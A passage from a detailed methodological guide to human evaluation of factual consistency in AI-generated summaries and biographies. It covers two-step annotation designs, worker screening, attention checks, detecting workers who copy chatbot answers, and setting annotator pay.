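Randomly removing good pairs barely changes the average over a large collection, because supported and unsupported pairs are removed at the same rate. A filter that consults the article would remove unsupported pairs more often and so distort the average.

Bad pairs left in do not cancel out in this way. If *s* is the score on the good pairs, *b* the share of all pairs that are bad, and *t* the share of bad pairs that workers accept, the measured score is

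(1 − b) × s + b × t

If the true score is 80 percent, 8.75 percent of the pairs are bad and workers reject all of the bad pairs, the measured score is 73 percent. The ranking of the models would stay the same if every model's texts produced the same share of bad pairs and workers treated them alike. But the share may depend on how a model writes, for example on how many event nouns it uses. Suppose model A has a true score of 80 percent with 2 percent bad pairs, and model B has a true score of 82 percent with 10 percent bad pairs. If workers reject all the bad pairs, A scores 78 percent and B scores 74 percent, so the less accurate model ranks higher. Researchers comparing models should therefore report the number of discarded pairs for each model.

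## Splitting the judgement into two steps

Researchers can ask workers directly whether the reference text supports each unit, but some ask an easier question first. The answer determines whether workers have to judge support at all, or which text they judge it against.

In some projects, workers first look for a name or place in the reference text, while in others they first decide whether a sentence makes sense. These questions take little time to answer, but a mistake in the first answer carries over to every judgement that depends on it.

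### First the answer, then the pair

Cattan and colleagues have workers judge question-answer pairs in two steps. In the first step, workers mark each answer as "covered" if the reference text mentions or implies it, and "not covered" otherwise. Every pair with an uncovered answer automatically becomes "not supported". In the second step, workers judge only the remaining pairs.

Suppose the measles summary had been about a woman. The article mentions no woman, so a worker would mark "a woman" as not covered. That one decision would settle both "Who died? A woman" and "Who got something? A woman".

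Another of their news summaries shows why step two is still necessary. According to the article, rescuers airlifted a paraglider with a serious leg injury. The accident happened at Slieve Gullion, but the rescue team had been training in the Annalong Valley, 30 miles away. The model's summary put the fall in the valley. The table follows that pair through both steps, with two invented pairs for comparison:

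| Pair | Step one | Step two | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fell? A paraglider | Covered | The injury and the rescue imply a fall | Supported |
| Where did someone fall? In the Annalong Valley in County Antrim | Covered, because the team trained in the valley | The fall happened elsewhere | Not supported |
| Where did someone fall? In the Alps | Not covered | Workers skip this pair | Not supported |

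The two steps also separate extrinsic errors from intrinsic ones, without workers having to learn either term. The Alps would be an extrinsic error because the article never mentions them, while the valley is an intrinsic error because the article mentions it in a different context.

Whether an error counts as extrinsic depends on how strictly workers read an answer. The answer about the valley also names County Antrim. If the article doesn't mention that county, a strict worker might mark the whole answer as not covered. The final label would be the same, but the error would count as extrinsic.

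Step one also misses new information that appears only in the question. In the ferry example, suppose a summary says that the lifeboat crew went on strike on Tuesday night. The pairs are "Who went on strike? The lifeboat crew" and "When did someone go on strike? On Tuesday night". Both answers pass because the crew and the night are in the news item. Workers then correctly reject the pairs in step two, but the strike is counted as an intrinsic error even though it is not in the news item.

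This matters most for biographies, which contain many sentences like "John is a musician". The collections used to train the parser did not cover such sentences, so Cattan and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write question-answer pairs like "Who is a musician? John". Such pairs make up 15 percent of the biography pairs. The answer is usually the subject of the biography, so it passes step one even if the profession is invented. The intrinsic errors in the data therefore probably include some invented facts, which affects comparisons with the extrinsic errors.

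### How a mistake in step one spreads

The measles article names the dead man, Gareth Colfer-Williams. A worker might look for the words "a man", not find them and mark the answer as not covered. "Who died? A man" and "Who got something? A man" would then both become "not supported", and the summary's score would fall from 7/12 to 5/12. In a one-step task, the worker would have to make the same mistake twice to lower the score that much.

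The opposite mistake does less harm. If a worker marks "a woman" as covered, both pairs go on to step two, where the worker can still reject them. If the worker does, only the type of error will be wrong. It would therefore make sense to tell workers to choose "covered" when in doubt.

Workers can go back to step one at any time and change their answers, but step two gives them little reason to look for mistakes, since they no longer have to judge the pairs that step one settled. With three workers per text, two can outvote a third who makes a mistake. Voting can't correct a misunderstanding that two of them share, for example about when a text "implies" an answer.

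Shared answers also affect the agreement score. When all three workers mark "a woman" as not covered, they have agreed once, but the score counts that agreement once for every pair that shares the answer. The same happens with disagreements, so the 3,098 pairs in the dataset represent fewer than 3,098 independent decisions.

### When the extra step saves time

Cattan and colleagues introduced step one to make annotation more efficient, but they did not compare it with a one-step version. Whether it saves time depends on the text. Let *a* be the number of different answers in a text and *m* the number of pairs that step one settles. If checking an answer takes time *t₁* and judging a pair takes *t₂*, the extra step saves time when

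a × t₁ < m × t₂

Suppose a summary has twelve pairs with eight different answers. One answer is not covered, and it occurs in two pairs. The worker checks eight answers to avoid judging two pairs, which saves time only if a check takes less than a quarter as long as a judgement. The step easily saves time when the text contains several invented names, but it is mostly extra work if the model rarely invents anything. Workers who have already found the answers in the article may also judge the pairs faster, which the formula does not take into account.

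### The texts in the dataset

Cattan and colleagues used the procedure on three kinds of text:

| | News summaries | Biographies | Answers from AI search engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text | The news article | The person's Wikipedia page | The web pages that the answer cites |
| Texts | 74 | 34 or 36 | 41 |
| Sentences | 74 | 229 | 189 |
| Question-answer pairs | 693 | 1,109 | 1,296 |
| Pairs per sentence | 9.4 | 4.8 | 6.9 |

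The paper gives the number of biographies as 34 in its text and 36 in its table. It also describes them as three to five sentences long, but the 229 sentences average more than six per biography by either count. Anyone reusing the data should count the biographies in the files.

The news summaries come from BART and PEGASUS, two models from 2019 and 2020. Workers saw both models' summaries of an article together. The search answers come from BingChat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Cattan and colleagues split the dataset in half, one half for developing automatic checkers and the other for testing them.

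### Does the sentence make sense?

In the human study for *FEQA*, the easier question was about the sentence itself. It was meant to catch incoherent sentences such as "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3 in the Premier League on Saturday." Workers followed a decision tree:

1. The worker sees only the summary sentence and decides whether it makes sense. Incomplete sentences count as nonsensical. A sentence with grammatical errors makes sense if its meaning is clear.
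2. If it makes sense, the worker says whether it is grammatical or has minor problems.
3. For a sentence that makes sense, workers read the article and decide whether it supports the sentence, without using general knowledge.
4. If it doesn't, they say whether the article lacks the information or conflicts with it.

The researchers drew 1,000 sentences for each of seven combinations of model and news collection, leaving out any that the model had copied. Five workers judged each sentence, and it counted as meaningful only if at least four said it made sense. Workers then compared a random 200 of the meaningful sentences with the articles. Judging whether a sentence makes sense doesn't require reading an article, so it is practical to ask workers that question about many sentences.

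Requiring four out of five workers to understand a sentence is a strict rule. If each worker has an 80 percent chance of making sense of a slightly garbled sentence, it would pass a simple majority vote 94 percent of the time but the four-of-five rule only 74 percent of the time. The sentences that reach the article check are therefore easier to read than the model's average output.

### What happens to nonsense in the error rate

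Wang and colleagues used only one step. Instead of asking a first question, they told workers to reject ungrammatical sentences. "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3" is grammatical, so the instruction doesn't strictly apply to it. But workers had to choose one of two answers, and "not consistent" is the natural choice because no article can support the claim that a team beat itself.

The two approaches give different error rates for the same summaries. Suppose a model writes 100 sentences. Ten are like the one about Chelsea, and the articles fail to support 18 of the other 90:

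| Treatment of nonsensical sentences | Errors / sentences | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in *FEQA* | 18/90 | 20% |
| Counted as unsupported | 28/100 | 28% |
| No rule, and workers accept half of them | 23/100 | 23% |

If a share *n* of the sentences is nonsensical and *e* is the error rate among the rest, counting nonsense as unsupported gives an overall error rate of n + (1 − n) × e.

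The choice can even change which model looks better. *FEQA*'s scores for XSum in 2020 include two weak models that were almost level:

| | Workers who said a sentence made sense | Workers who said a meaningful sentence was supported | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator model | 65.9% | 40.3% | 27% |
| Convolutional model | 70.9% | 39.0% | 28% |

The pointer-generator model does slightly better if nonsense is left out and slightly worse if it counts as an error. The last column is a rough estimate because the scores are average shares of workers, not shares of sentences. The gaps are too small to show that either model was better.

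Leaving out nonsense removes some of the most obvious errors from the error rate. *FEQA*'s list of nonsense also includes a sentence in which Stoke City moved up the table "with victory over Stoke City at Stoke". If the model had named some other wrong opponent, the sentence would have made sense and counted as a factual error. A project that filters out nonsense should therefore publish both scores, as *FEQA* does.

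### Hiding the reference text

Rashkin and colleagues set a higher standard in their first step. Annotators saw the generated text without the reference text and said whether *all* of its information was interpretable. The interface then showed the reference text only to annotators who answered yes, and they judged whether it fully supported the generated text. Five annotators judged each item.

One of their examples is a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*. A user asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". This reply is interpretable because annotators can see the earlier turns and work out who "he" is. The reply "the band was The Beatles" is not interpretable, because nothing in the conversation shows which band it means. A news summary has no earlier turns, so it has to be clear on its own.

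In the ferry example, a summary might read "It ran aground near Port Hale." This sentence would probably pass *FEQA*'s first question because it makes sense, but it would fail Rashkin and colleagues' question because a reader can't tell what ran aground. A worker with the news item on the screen knows it was the ferry and could easily label the sentence "supported" without noticing the problem.

Rashkin and colleagues expected this kind of leniency. People are used to cooperating in conversation, so they fill gaps for the speaker, especially if the missing context is in front of them. The researchers found in their experiments that hiding the reference text during the first step was "crucial" for getting annotators to judge interpretability strictly.

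Annotators could also flag an item as impossible to judge, for example because part of it had failed to load or the reference text needed expert knowledge. The item then left that annotator's queue, but others could still rate it. This kept technical failures from counting against the model.

The support score covers only interpretable texts. If annotators find 90 percent of a model's texts interpretable and 80 percent of those supported, 72 percent of all its texts pass both tests. This combined figure is comparable to the result of a one-step study that counts unclear texts as errors.

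### Separate groups for units and labels

Min and colleagues had one group of annotators correct the atomic facts and another label them. The second group first decided whether each fact was relevant to the request for a biography, then checked only the relevant ones against Wikipedia.

This division lets fact-checkers concentrate on the evidence, but they depend on the list they receive. If the first group overlooks a claim, the fact-checkers never label it. If the first group leaves two claims in one fact, the fact-checkers have to give both a single label. Comparing two fact-checkers' labels doesn't reveal these problems, because both work from the same list.

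The relevance question has a large effect on the scores, because irrelevant facts stay in the total. Min and colleagues' published label shares from 2023 make it possible to work out the scores without them:

| | Irrelevant facts counted | Irrelevant facts left out |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42% | 49% |
| ChatGPT | 58% | 65% |
| PerplexityAI | 71% | 85% |

PerplexityAI gains most because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. About a quarter of its biographies contained material that was irrelevant in its own right, compared with about 1 percent for the other two systems. Including such material in the total is reasonable if the score is meant to measure how useful a biography is, but the second column is a better measure of factual errors.

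Other facts are irrelevant only because they elaborate on an unsupported one, so one wrong label can cause another. In the biography of Ylona Garcia, labelling her appearances in two programmes unsupported also made the statements that they were TV shows irrelevant. If one of those two labels was wrong, correcting it would also change the label of the dependent fact, and the sentence's score would rise from 4/8 to 6/8.

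### Whom is the biography about?

Checking each fact separately can miss an error that arises only when the facts are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football figure. A model wrote a biography that merged the two men, combining the swimmer's birth in 1936 with the football figure's death in 1970. Min and colleagues' method gives this biography a score of 100 percent because each fact has support somewhere in Wikipedia.

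Chiang and Lee therefore had annotators first decide how many people a text appeared to describe, using the text alone and ignoring anything they knew about the name. The annotators then linked each apparent person to one Wikipedia page and checked all the facts about that person against only that page. The first step here determines the reference text for the second and doesn't remove any facts from the task.

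Three freelancers labelled 300 biographies by three models, all of people with ambiguous names. They also labelled the facts under Min and colleagues' rule, which accepts support from any Wikipedia page:

| | Any Wikipedia page | One page per person | People described, average | Actual people mixed in, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
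| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually made clear that it was describing more than one person. Llama tended to merge them into one, so it fell from second place to third. The models are from 2023, and Chiang and Lee deliberately chose ambiguous names, so the drop would be smaller for biographies in general.

The score depends heavily on which page annotators choose in the first step. Suppose a text describes one person but takes six facts from the swimmer's page and four from the footballer's. It scores 6/10 if annotators link it to the swimmer and 4/10 if they link it to the footballer. The annotators were supposed to choose the page of the text's central figure, which is hard to identify if the model has mixed two people almost equally.

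### Does splitting itself help?

Among these projects, the most direct support for splitting the judgement comes from Rashkin and colleagues' experience with hiding the reference text. That experience supports asking annotators whether a text is clear before showing them the reference text. It doesn't show that Cattan and colleagues' first step would help, because workers in that project see the reference text throughout.

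Chiang and Lee measured agreement separately for each step, on ten biographies per model. In 90 to 100 percent of the biographies, two annotators agreed on the number of people described. They agreed on 74 to 85 percent of the labels for individual facts. The first step seems easier, but ten biographies is a very small sample, and it is easy to agree on the number when a model nearly always describes one person. Agreement on the facts was lowest for Llama, which merged people the most, possibly because annotators who link the same biography to different pages then disagree about many facts at once.

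Chiang and Lee's procedure counts a fact as supported only if it is true of the right person, a requirement the older rule lacked. This is a good reason to use it for ambiguous names. But because the procedure changes what counts as supported, its lower scores are not evidence that splitting the judgement makes annotators more accurate.

Cattan and colleagues' workers agreed with each other more often than the annotators who had labelled the same collection of news summaries word by word. They credit the small unit of annotation, because workers only have to assess one relation at a time. But the workers and their training also differed, so the unit may not be the only cause.

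To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give the same pairs to two groups of equally trained workers, one with the first step and one without. They could compare the time taken, the agreement and the number of labels that match those of careful experts. Neither Cattan and colleagues nor *FEQA* made this comparison. Including it in a pilot would take little extra work, since the pairs and instructions already exist and the one-step group needs only the second half of the interface.

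## Recruiting, training and checking workers

Any annotation protocol depends on workers reading both texts, and many online workers don't. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) gave the same task to two groups of Mechanical Turk workers. Agreement (alpha) was 0.534 in the group that had passed a test and a trial of about an hour, compared with 0.080, little better than chance, in the group that had met only the usual entry requirements.

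### Entry requirements and tests

The easiest way to screen workers is to use records the marketplace already keeps. Wang and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States with at least 1,000 approved HITs and an approval rate of at least 98 percent. The approval rate is the share of a worker's submissions that task posters accepted. Zhang and colleagues required 99 percent.

The group with an alpha of 0.080 met these seemingly strict requirements. Approval rates are not very informative if researchers accept bad work. Zhang and colleagues accepted everyone's work, including that of 62 workers who failed an attention check, so those workers kept their high rates for the next project. Rejecting work would make the rates more informative, but rejected workers lose their pay, and if a check is badly designed, they lose it because of the researchers' mistake.

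Now that Mechanical Turk has closed, researchers can no longer use its approval records, but Prolific offers similar filters. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) used Prolific to recruit native English speakers in the United Kingdom and the United States with approval rates above 90 percent, but these filters did not ensure good work either.

A qualification test tries workers out on something close to the real task. In *DELUCIONQA* (Sadat, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), workers checked a chatbot's answers to questions about a Jeep against passages from the car's manual. They first read a test passage and three answer sentences, and said whether the passage supported each sentence, conflicted with it or did neither. Only those who got all three right went on to the paid questions. Someone guessing at random would have about a 4 percent chance of passing, or (1/3)³.

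Fewer guessers pass longer tests. With ten yes/no questions and a required perfect score, only one guesser in 1,024 would pass. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) required a perfect score on ten questions that tested English comprehension and resembled the actual tasks. Requiring a perfect score also excludes some good workers. A careful worker who answers each question correctly 95 percent of the time has only about a 60 percent chance of getting all ten right.

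### From 200 workers to eight

Zhang and colleagues' procedure is unusually well documented because they counted the workers at every stage:

| Stage | Workers remaining |
|---|---|
| Met the entry requirements and took the test | 200 |
| Passed the attention check in the test | 138 |
| Made no mistakes or only one | 26 |
| Started the long trial | 19 |
| Finished the trial | 12 |
| Finished the real task within a week | 8 |

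Before the test, workers took a lesson on six qualities of a summary, including whether the article supported everything in it. In an earlier draft, Zhang and colleagues show the practice screens, where the correct answer and an explanation appear after each choice. Workers then had to restate the instructions in their own words. In the test, they read three articles, each with a summary, and answered yes or no for each quality. The researchers compared these answers with their own. The attention check was a highlighted instruction to ignore the question and select particular answers.

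The trial tested whether workers could sustain the work over ten HITs, each with an article and four summaries. Workers rated how well each summary captured the important information. After seven HITs, the confidence interval for agreement between workers still ran from −0.18 to 0.44, so their agreement might have been due to chance. After eight, it ran from 0.06 to 0.44, so the trial needed at least eight HITs to show that workers were doing better than chance.

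One worker who had passed the test submitted most of the trial HITs in less time than it takes to read the article at 130 words per minute. Excluding this worker raised the group's alpha from 0.396 to 0.454. Passing a test shows that workers can do the task, but they may stop trying after they qualify.

In the real task, workers compared four summaries with a reference summary and answered two questions. One was how much of each summary's information was also in the reference summary, which is close to judging whether the information is supported. On this question, the selected workers reached an alpha of 0.558, compared with 0.087 for unselected workers.

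Zhang and colleagues also tried filtering the unselected workers' answers afterwards. They first kept only people who had taken long enough to read the texts and had finished at least three HITs. This left 25 of 276 workers, and agreement hardly changed. MACE, a statistical program that estimates each worker's reliability from the pattern of everyone's answers, raised alpha to 0.380 by discarding four fifths of the workers. A stricter setting raised alpha to 0.754 but left 12 of the 30 HITs with no answers. Selecting workers beforehand avoids paying for answers that researchers will discard.

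It is less clear whether the selected workers were right. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between their scores and those of experts was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. The interval is so wide that the workers may have matched the experts fairly well or systematically contradicted them. Zhang and colleagues therefore call their workers "high-agreement" and suggest adding a correctness check to the trial.

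### Training with personal feedback

Training can make good annotators of some people whom a test would keep out because they don't understand the task. Cattan and colleagues used a method called controlled crowdsourcing. Roit, Klein and colleagues developed it in *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation* (2019) for a related but harder task, in which workers wrote the question-answer pairs themselves.

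Their procedure had five steps:

1. They opened a first round of annotation to everyone.
2. They contacted the workers who had done reasonably well and asked them to read a short guide to the difficult points.
3. Those workers annotated 15 predicates for practice. A program compared the results with an expert's, and a trainer emailed each worker about mistakes and missing answers.
4. The workers did a second practice round of 15 predicates and again received feedback.
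5. The researchers kept the best workers and reviewed about 1 percent of their later work.

Training each worker took about two paid hours of the worker's time and about half an hour of the trainer's. Of the 30 people trained, 11 stayed. The trainer spent about 15 hours in total, or a little under an hour and a half for each worker who stayed.

Roit and colleagues compared the result with an earlier collection by untrained workers, using 100 predicates that experts had annotated. The trained workers found 95.5 percent of the pairs in the expert set, while the earlier workers found 70.5 percent. Precision, the share of pairs that were correct, was similar, at 88.0 and 86.4 percent. The gain can't be attributed to training alone, because the new protocol also had two workers write pairs for each predicate and a third merge them. In the earlier protocol, a single worker wrote the pairs and others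 only checked them.

*QA-Align* (2021) provides some evidence that trained workers do well even without this merging step. The project selected and trained its workers by the same method, but had only one person annotate each predicate in its evaluation data. When checked against an expert's work, these annotations matched the quality that Roit and colleagues had reported.

For QASemConsistency, Cattan and colleagues trained workers using slides with several examples of each step, and continued to give them personal feedback during the paid task. They also encouraged workers to justify their decisions in written notes, hoping this would make them think harder.

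Feedback is particularly useful for criteria that leave room for interpretation, such as whether an answer is "supported" by an article. A worker who accepts an answer only if the article uses the same words will probably repeat the mistake in every text. Researchers can correct this habit with one email, whereas they would learn from a failed attention check only that something was wrong.

Feedback teaches workers the trainer's opinions as well as the rules. If the trainer reads a rule too strictly, all the workers will learn to do the same, and both their agreement and the number of wrong labels will rise. It would therefore be wise to have someone other than the trainer judge a sample of the texts independently.

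### Time limits, control sentences and written reasons

Wang and colleagues relied on three checks built into every task, and most of a worker's pay depended on passing all three. They did not describe any training.

The first was a time check, which workers failed if they finished in under 30 seconds. This limit catches only people who barely look at the article. The average XSum article has 431 words, which take more than three minutes to read at 130 words per minute, or about 100 seconds at twice that speed. A much higher minimum would catch more careless workers, but it would also penalize those who quickly find the relevant passage.

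The second check used two control sentences: an exact copy of a sentence from the article, which workers should mark "consistent", and a corrupted mixture of two article sentences, which they should mark "not consistent". For the ferry story, the corrupted sentence could be "A lifeboat crew ran aground near Port Hale on Tuesday night." Every word is in the news item, so a worker who only looks for matching words will wrongly mark it "consistent".

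Suppose a worker doesn't read anything and answers "consistent" with probability *p*. The worker gets the copied sentence right with probability *p* and the corrupted one right with probability 1 − *p*. The chance of passing both is

p × (1 − p)

Suppose a worker checks one copied sentence and one corrupted sentence, guessing "consistent" independently each time with probability *p*. The chance of getting both right is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4, when *p* is 1/2. A worker who always answers "consistent" fails on the corrupted sentence, and one who always answers "not consistent" fails on the copied sentence.

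Most sentences in such projects are supported, so a worker can look competent by answering "supported" every time without reading. In Sadat and colleagues' data, 77 percent of sentences were supported, and this worker would have matched about 77 percent of the final labels. Including a corrupted sentence as a control helps identify such workers because "supported" is the wrong answer for it.

All this assumes that workers had to get both controls right. Wang and colleagues write that workers fail the check if they fail "to answer both of these examples correctly", which could also mean that only workers who get both wrong fail. Under that rule, a worker who guesses would pass three times out of four, and one who always answers "consistent" would pass every time. The stricter reading is much more likely, because the looser rule would make the check almost useless.

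Even the strict rule lets some guessers through. Suppose that 20 of 100 workers guess and the other 80 read carefully, with a 95 percent chance of passing a pair of controls:

| | Guessers who pass | Careful workers who pass | Guessers among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of controls | 5 | 76 | 6% |
| Two pairs of controls | about 1 | 72 | 2% |

A second pair removes most of the remaining guessers at the cost of four more careful workers.

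For the third check, workers had to write a short reason for each verdict. A reason such as "the article says Tuesday, not Monday" shows that the worker found the right passage. Reasons also help researchers tell careless answers from defensible ones. On the Mechanical Turk form shown in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), workers also gave a brief explanation and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Reasons take time to read, though. Wang and colleagues collected three annotations for each of 474 summaries, or 1,422 submissions, many with reasons for several sentences.

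### Deliberately wrong machine labels

Some of the texts in Lee and colleagues' study were over 10,000 words long. To make the task manageable, the interface highlighted the passages most similar to the summary sentence. It also showed a language model's label with a one-sentence reason, so workers could simply have agreed with the model every time.

Lee and colleagues turned 20 percent of the tasks into attention checks. In these, they inserted a random sentence that the text clearly did not support and chose the machine label themselves. Workers had to accept the label if it marked the sentence as an error and reject it if it marked the sentence as factually correct. The researchers rejected submissions that failed and banned workers who failed repeatedly.

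These checks catch different people from those that Wang and colleagues' controls catch:

| Worker's strategy | Wang and colleagues: one copied and one corrupted sentence | Lee and colleagues: two unsupported sentences, one with a wrong machine label |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | Passes 25% of the time | Passes 25% of the time |
| Always says the sentence is supported | Fails | Fails |
| Always says the sentence is an error | Fails | Passes |
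| Always agrees with the machine | No machine label shown | Fails |

Workers who mark everything as an error pass the second set because the right answer is always "error". Adding a supported sentence with a machine label of "false" would catch these workers.

Agreement (alpha) rose from 0.28 without the model's labels to 0.55 with them, and to 0.63 when workers also saw the model's reasons. Workers overruled 19 percent of the model's error labels and 2.6 percent of its "no error" labels. Because the model found few errors, these corrections made up only 976 of 24,399 judgements, or 4 percent.

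Some of the increase in agreement may therefore come from workers following the same model's labels. The attention checks don't rule this out, because a random sentence is much easier to spot than a real mistake by the model. A worker might reject the label on an obviously irrelevant sentence and still trust the model's label when a date has been subtly changed. A better test would use real sentences that the model had labelled incorrectly, though experts would first have to find them.

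### Comparing workers with an expert

Sadat and colleagues used a more direct check. They had an expert label 30 randomly chosen examples and compared the labels with the workers' majority vote:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 97.7% | 95.6% | 96.6% |
| Neither supported nor in conflict | 89.5% | 94.4% | 91.9% |

Precision is the share of the workers' labels that the expert confirmed, and recall is the share of the expert's labels that the workers also gave. F1 combines the two. The expert gave a different label to about one in ten of the sentences that workers called "neither".

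The comparison supports the workers' labels, but it doesn't show whether workers recognize contradictions, because none of the sampled sentences contradicted the manual. A random sample will often miss a rare category, so researchers who care about one should also pick some examples that workers assigned to it and some that workers might have missed.

The workers also had to hold Amazon's "Master" status and have at least 10,000 approved tasks, so the result doesn't show how well the three-sentence test would work on a less experienced group.

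### When most workers fail

Schmidtová and colleagues took nearly all the usual precautions. They ran three pilot studies, filtered workers on Prolific and offered a bonus for passing the attention checks. The 124 workers compared short, model-written hotel advertisements with longer descriptions of the hotels and marked any errors. Each worker judged eight real examples and two attention checks. One check was an advertisement that listed views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai.

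Only 24 percent of the workers passed. Experts at the travel company Trivago then examined 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. Workers tended to mark too much, especially when the descriptions were long. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a piece of information assumed it was missing, although the instructions encouraged them to use the browser's search function.

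Researchers who discover such a high failure rate after collecting their annotations have few good options. Schmidtová and colleagues had two workers judge each example. If the 76 percent failure rate were spread evenly, discarding everyone who failed would leave 58 percent of the examples (0.76²) with no annotation and only about 6 percent with two. They kept the noisy data because they could not annotate enough examples themselves. A pilot that measures the pass rate lets researchers change the task before spending the budget.

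Asking workers to mark words may have contributed to the failures. In an older set of annotations of the same kind of text, workers sorted whole advertisements into four categories, and about two thirds passed the single attention check. The groups and checks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that fewer workers can follow instructions for marking words than for categorizing whole advertisements.

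Long texts are probably harder to check reliably in general. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared crowd workers' majority votes with expert labels on two tasks about summaries of novels. The votes were 86.8 percent accurate when workers only had to find a given fact in a summary, but 67.8 percent accurate when they had to check a summary sentence against a passage of roughly 3,000 words. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern, with an alpha of 0.63 to 0.78 for short texts and 0.42 to 0.65 for long ones, even with the machine's help.

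Some researchers give up on crowd workers after a trial. For *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*, Zhu, Qi and Lau (2023) wanted annotators to sort errors in dialogue summaries into six classes, such as a wrong person or a wrong causal link. A trial on Mechanical Turk "did not yield meaningful results" despite strict filters, so they instead recruited 12 students, nine of whom were doing PhDs in language technology.

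The students also found the task difficult. Pairs of students had kappas of 0.39 to 0.59 for whether a sentence contained an error and 0.25 to 0.44 for the class of error before they discussed their disagreements. If specialists agree this little, stricter recruitment alone won't solve the problem. The task may need simpler questions or shorter texts.

### Workers who use chatbots

A worker can now paste both texts into a chatbot and copy its answer. Most of the checks above target people who click without reading, so they offer little protection against this. Two language models, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, passed the attention check that three quarters of Schmidtová and colleagues' workers failed. A chatbot can also write a convincing explanation in seconds, so a written explanation no longer shows that a person found the passage.

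Answers copied from a language model may be more accurate than the worker's own. On Deng and colleagues' novel passages, GPT-4o matched the experts' labels 91.6 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent for the crowd. But researchers can get a model's labels directly, without paying workers to copy them. And if they use the copied labels to test an automatic checker, they may be comparing one language model with another, or a model with itself.

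Copying answers from a chatbot also makes agreement scores misleading. Suppose three workers copy their answers from the same chatbot, which is wrong on 8 of 100 pairs. The workers agree perfectly, and the majority vote is wrong on all eight. Three people working independently who each made eight mistakes, all on different pairs, would agree less often, but the majority vote would correct every mistake.

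Schmidtová and colleagues did not measure how many of their workers used chatbots, and the low pass rate is not enough to tell. Like the workers, GPT-4o marked too many passages as errors. It marked 556 in the study's texts, while each of the two sets of human annotations contained about 320. A worker who copied from it would therefore not necessarily have stood out.

Behaviour during the task can still reveal some cheating. An interface can record how long workers spend on each answer, whether they paste text and whether they switch to another window. Nearly identical wording in several workers' reasons is also suspicious. These signs are inconclusive, because honest workers may look up a difficult term in another window, as Cattan and colleagues allowed, and cheats can wait before submitting so that their times look normal.

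A more specific test would use pairs that experts have judged and that popular chatbots get wrong. If a careful worker has an 80 percent chance of judging each pair correctly, the chance of getting all five wrong in a set of five is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. A worker who gives the chatbot's answer on all five has therefore probably copied it. However, pairs that chatbots get wrong may also be hard for people. If careful workers get only half of them right, about 3 percent will get all five wrong without copying. The researchers would also have to replace the pairs whenever a new model could judge them correctly.

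Small, trained groups are easier to check because the researchers know the workers and already read their explanations. A trainer can learn more by asking why a worker rejected a pair, and which sentence in the article decided it, than by adding another automatic check.

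## Setting pay and estimating the cost

Online annotators usually earn a piece rate, a fixed sum per task. Minimum wages and platform rules are hourly, so researchers need to know how long a task takes before they can tell what they are really paying. The conversion is

piece rate = hourly rate × minutes per task ÷ 60

Tang and colleagues wanted to pay $15 an hour for their comparison of rating and ranking. They annotated some examples themselves and found that a block of five articles with twenty summaries usually took about 20 minutes, so they paid $5 per block. With three workers per block, 100 articles cost $300 for each answer format.

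Twenty minutes looks tight for the longer articles. Five DailyMail articles of average length have about 3,300 words, which take about 25 minutes to read at 130 words per minute or 13 minutes at 260, and the worker must also judge twenty summaries. A worker who needed 30 minutes earned $10 an hour.

### Timing a pilot

Researchers probably work faster than newcomers because they know the task, so timing people from the platform where it will run is safer. Prolific's *Study cost* suggests testing a study on friends or colleagues, or running a small pilot on the platform. In Prolific's example, a study pays £3 for an estimated 20 minutes, or £9 an hour. If participants take 30 minutes, the rate falls to £6 an hour, the lowest the platform allows.

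Prolific calculates the hourly rate from the median of the actual completion times. The median is a sensible choice because one person who leaves the page open over lunch barely changes it, but it doesn't show how much earnings vary. If five pilot workers take 12, 15, 20, 30 and 45 minutes over a $5 block, the median rate is $15 an hour, but the fastest worker earns $25 and the slowest $6.67. If the slow workers are the careful ones, a fixed payment per block gives the lowest hourly pay to the people who do the best work.

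Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but researchers then bear the cost of slow work. Min and colleagues paid their freelancers this way.

Small errors in estimating how long a task takes become expensive in a large project. Sadat and colleagues had three workers judge each of 2,038 chatbot answers, with three answers per set, for a total of about 2,038 completed sets. At their rate of $10 an hour, each extra minute per set would add about $340.

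### Published rates

Two more projects published what they paid annotators. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had three Upwork freelancers check every sentence in 96 summaries of short stories. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) had workers explain each verdict, pick out a sentence as evidence, and write instructions and a corrected summary if they found an error.

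| Study | Year | Task | Pay per task | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2020 | One news summary | $0.15, plus $0.85 for passing all checks | Over $15 |
| Tang and colleagues | 2022 | Five articles, twenty summaries | $5 | $15 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2022 | One news summary, with explanation and correction | $1.20 to $2.00 | $12 |
| Min and colleagues | 2023 | One biography | About $4 | $15 to $25 |
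| Sadat and colleagues | 2023 | Three chatbot answers | – | $10 |
| Subbiah and colleagues | 2024 | 96 story summaries | $100 | – |
| Cattan and colleagues | 2024 | Two news summaries | $1.50 | – |
| | | Two biographies | $3.00 | – |
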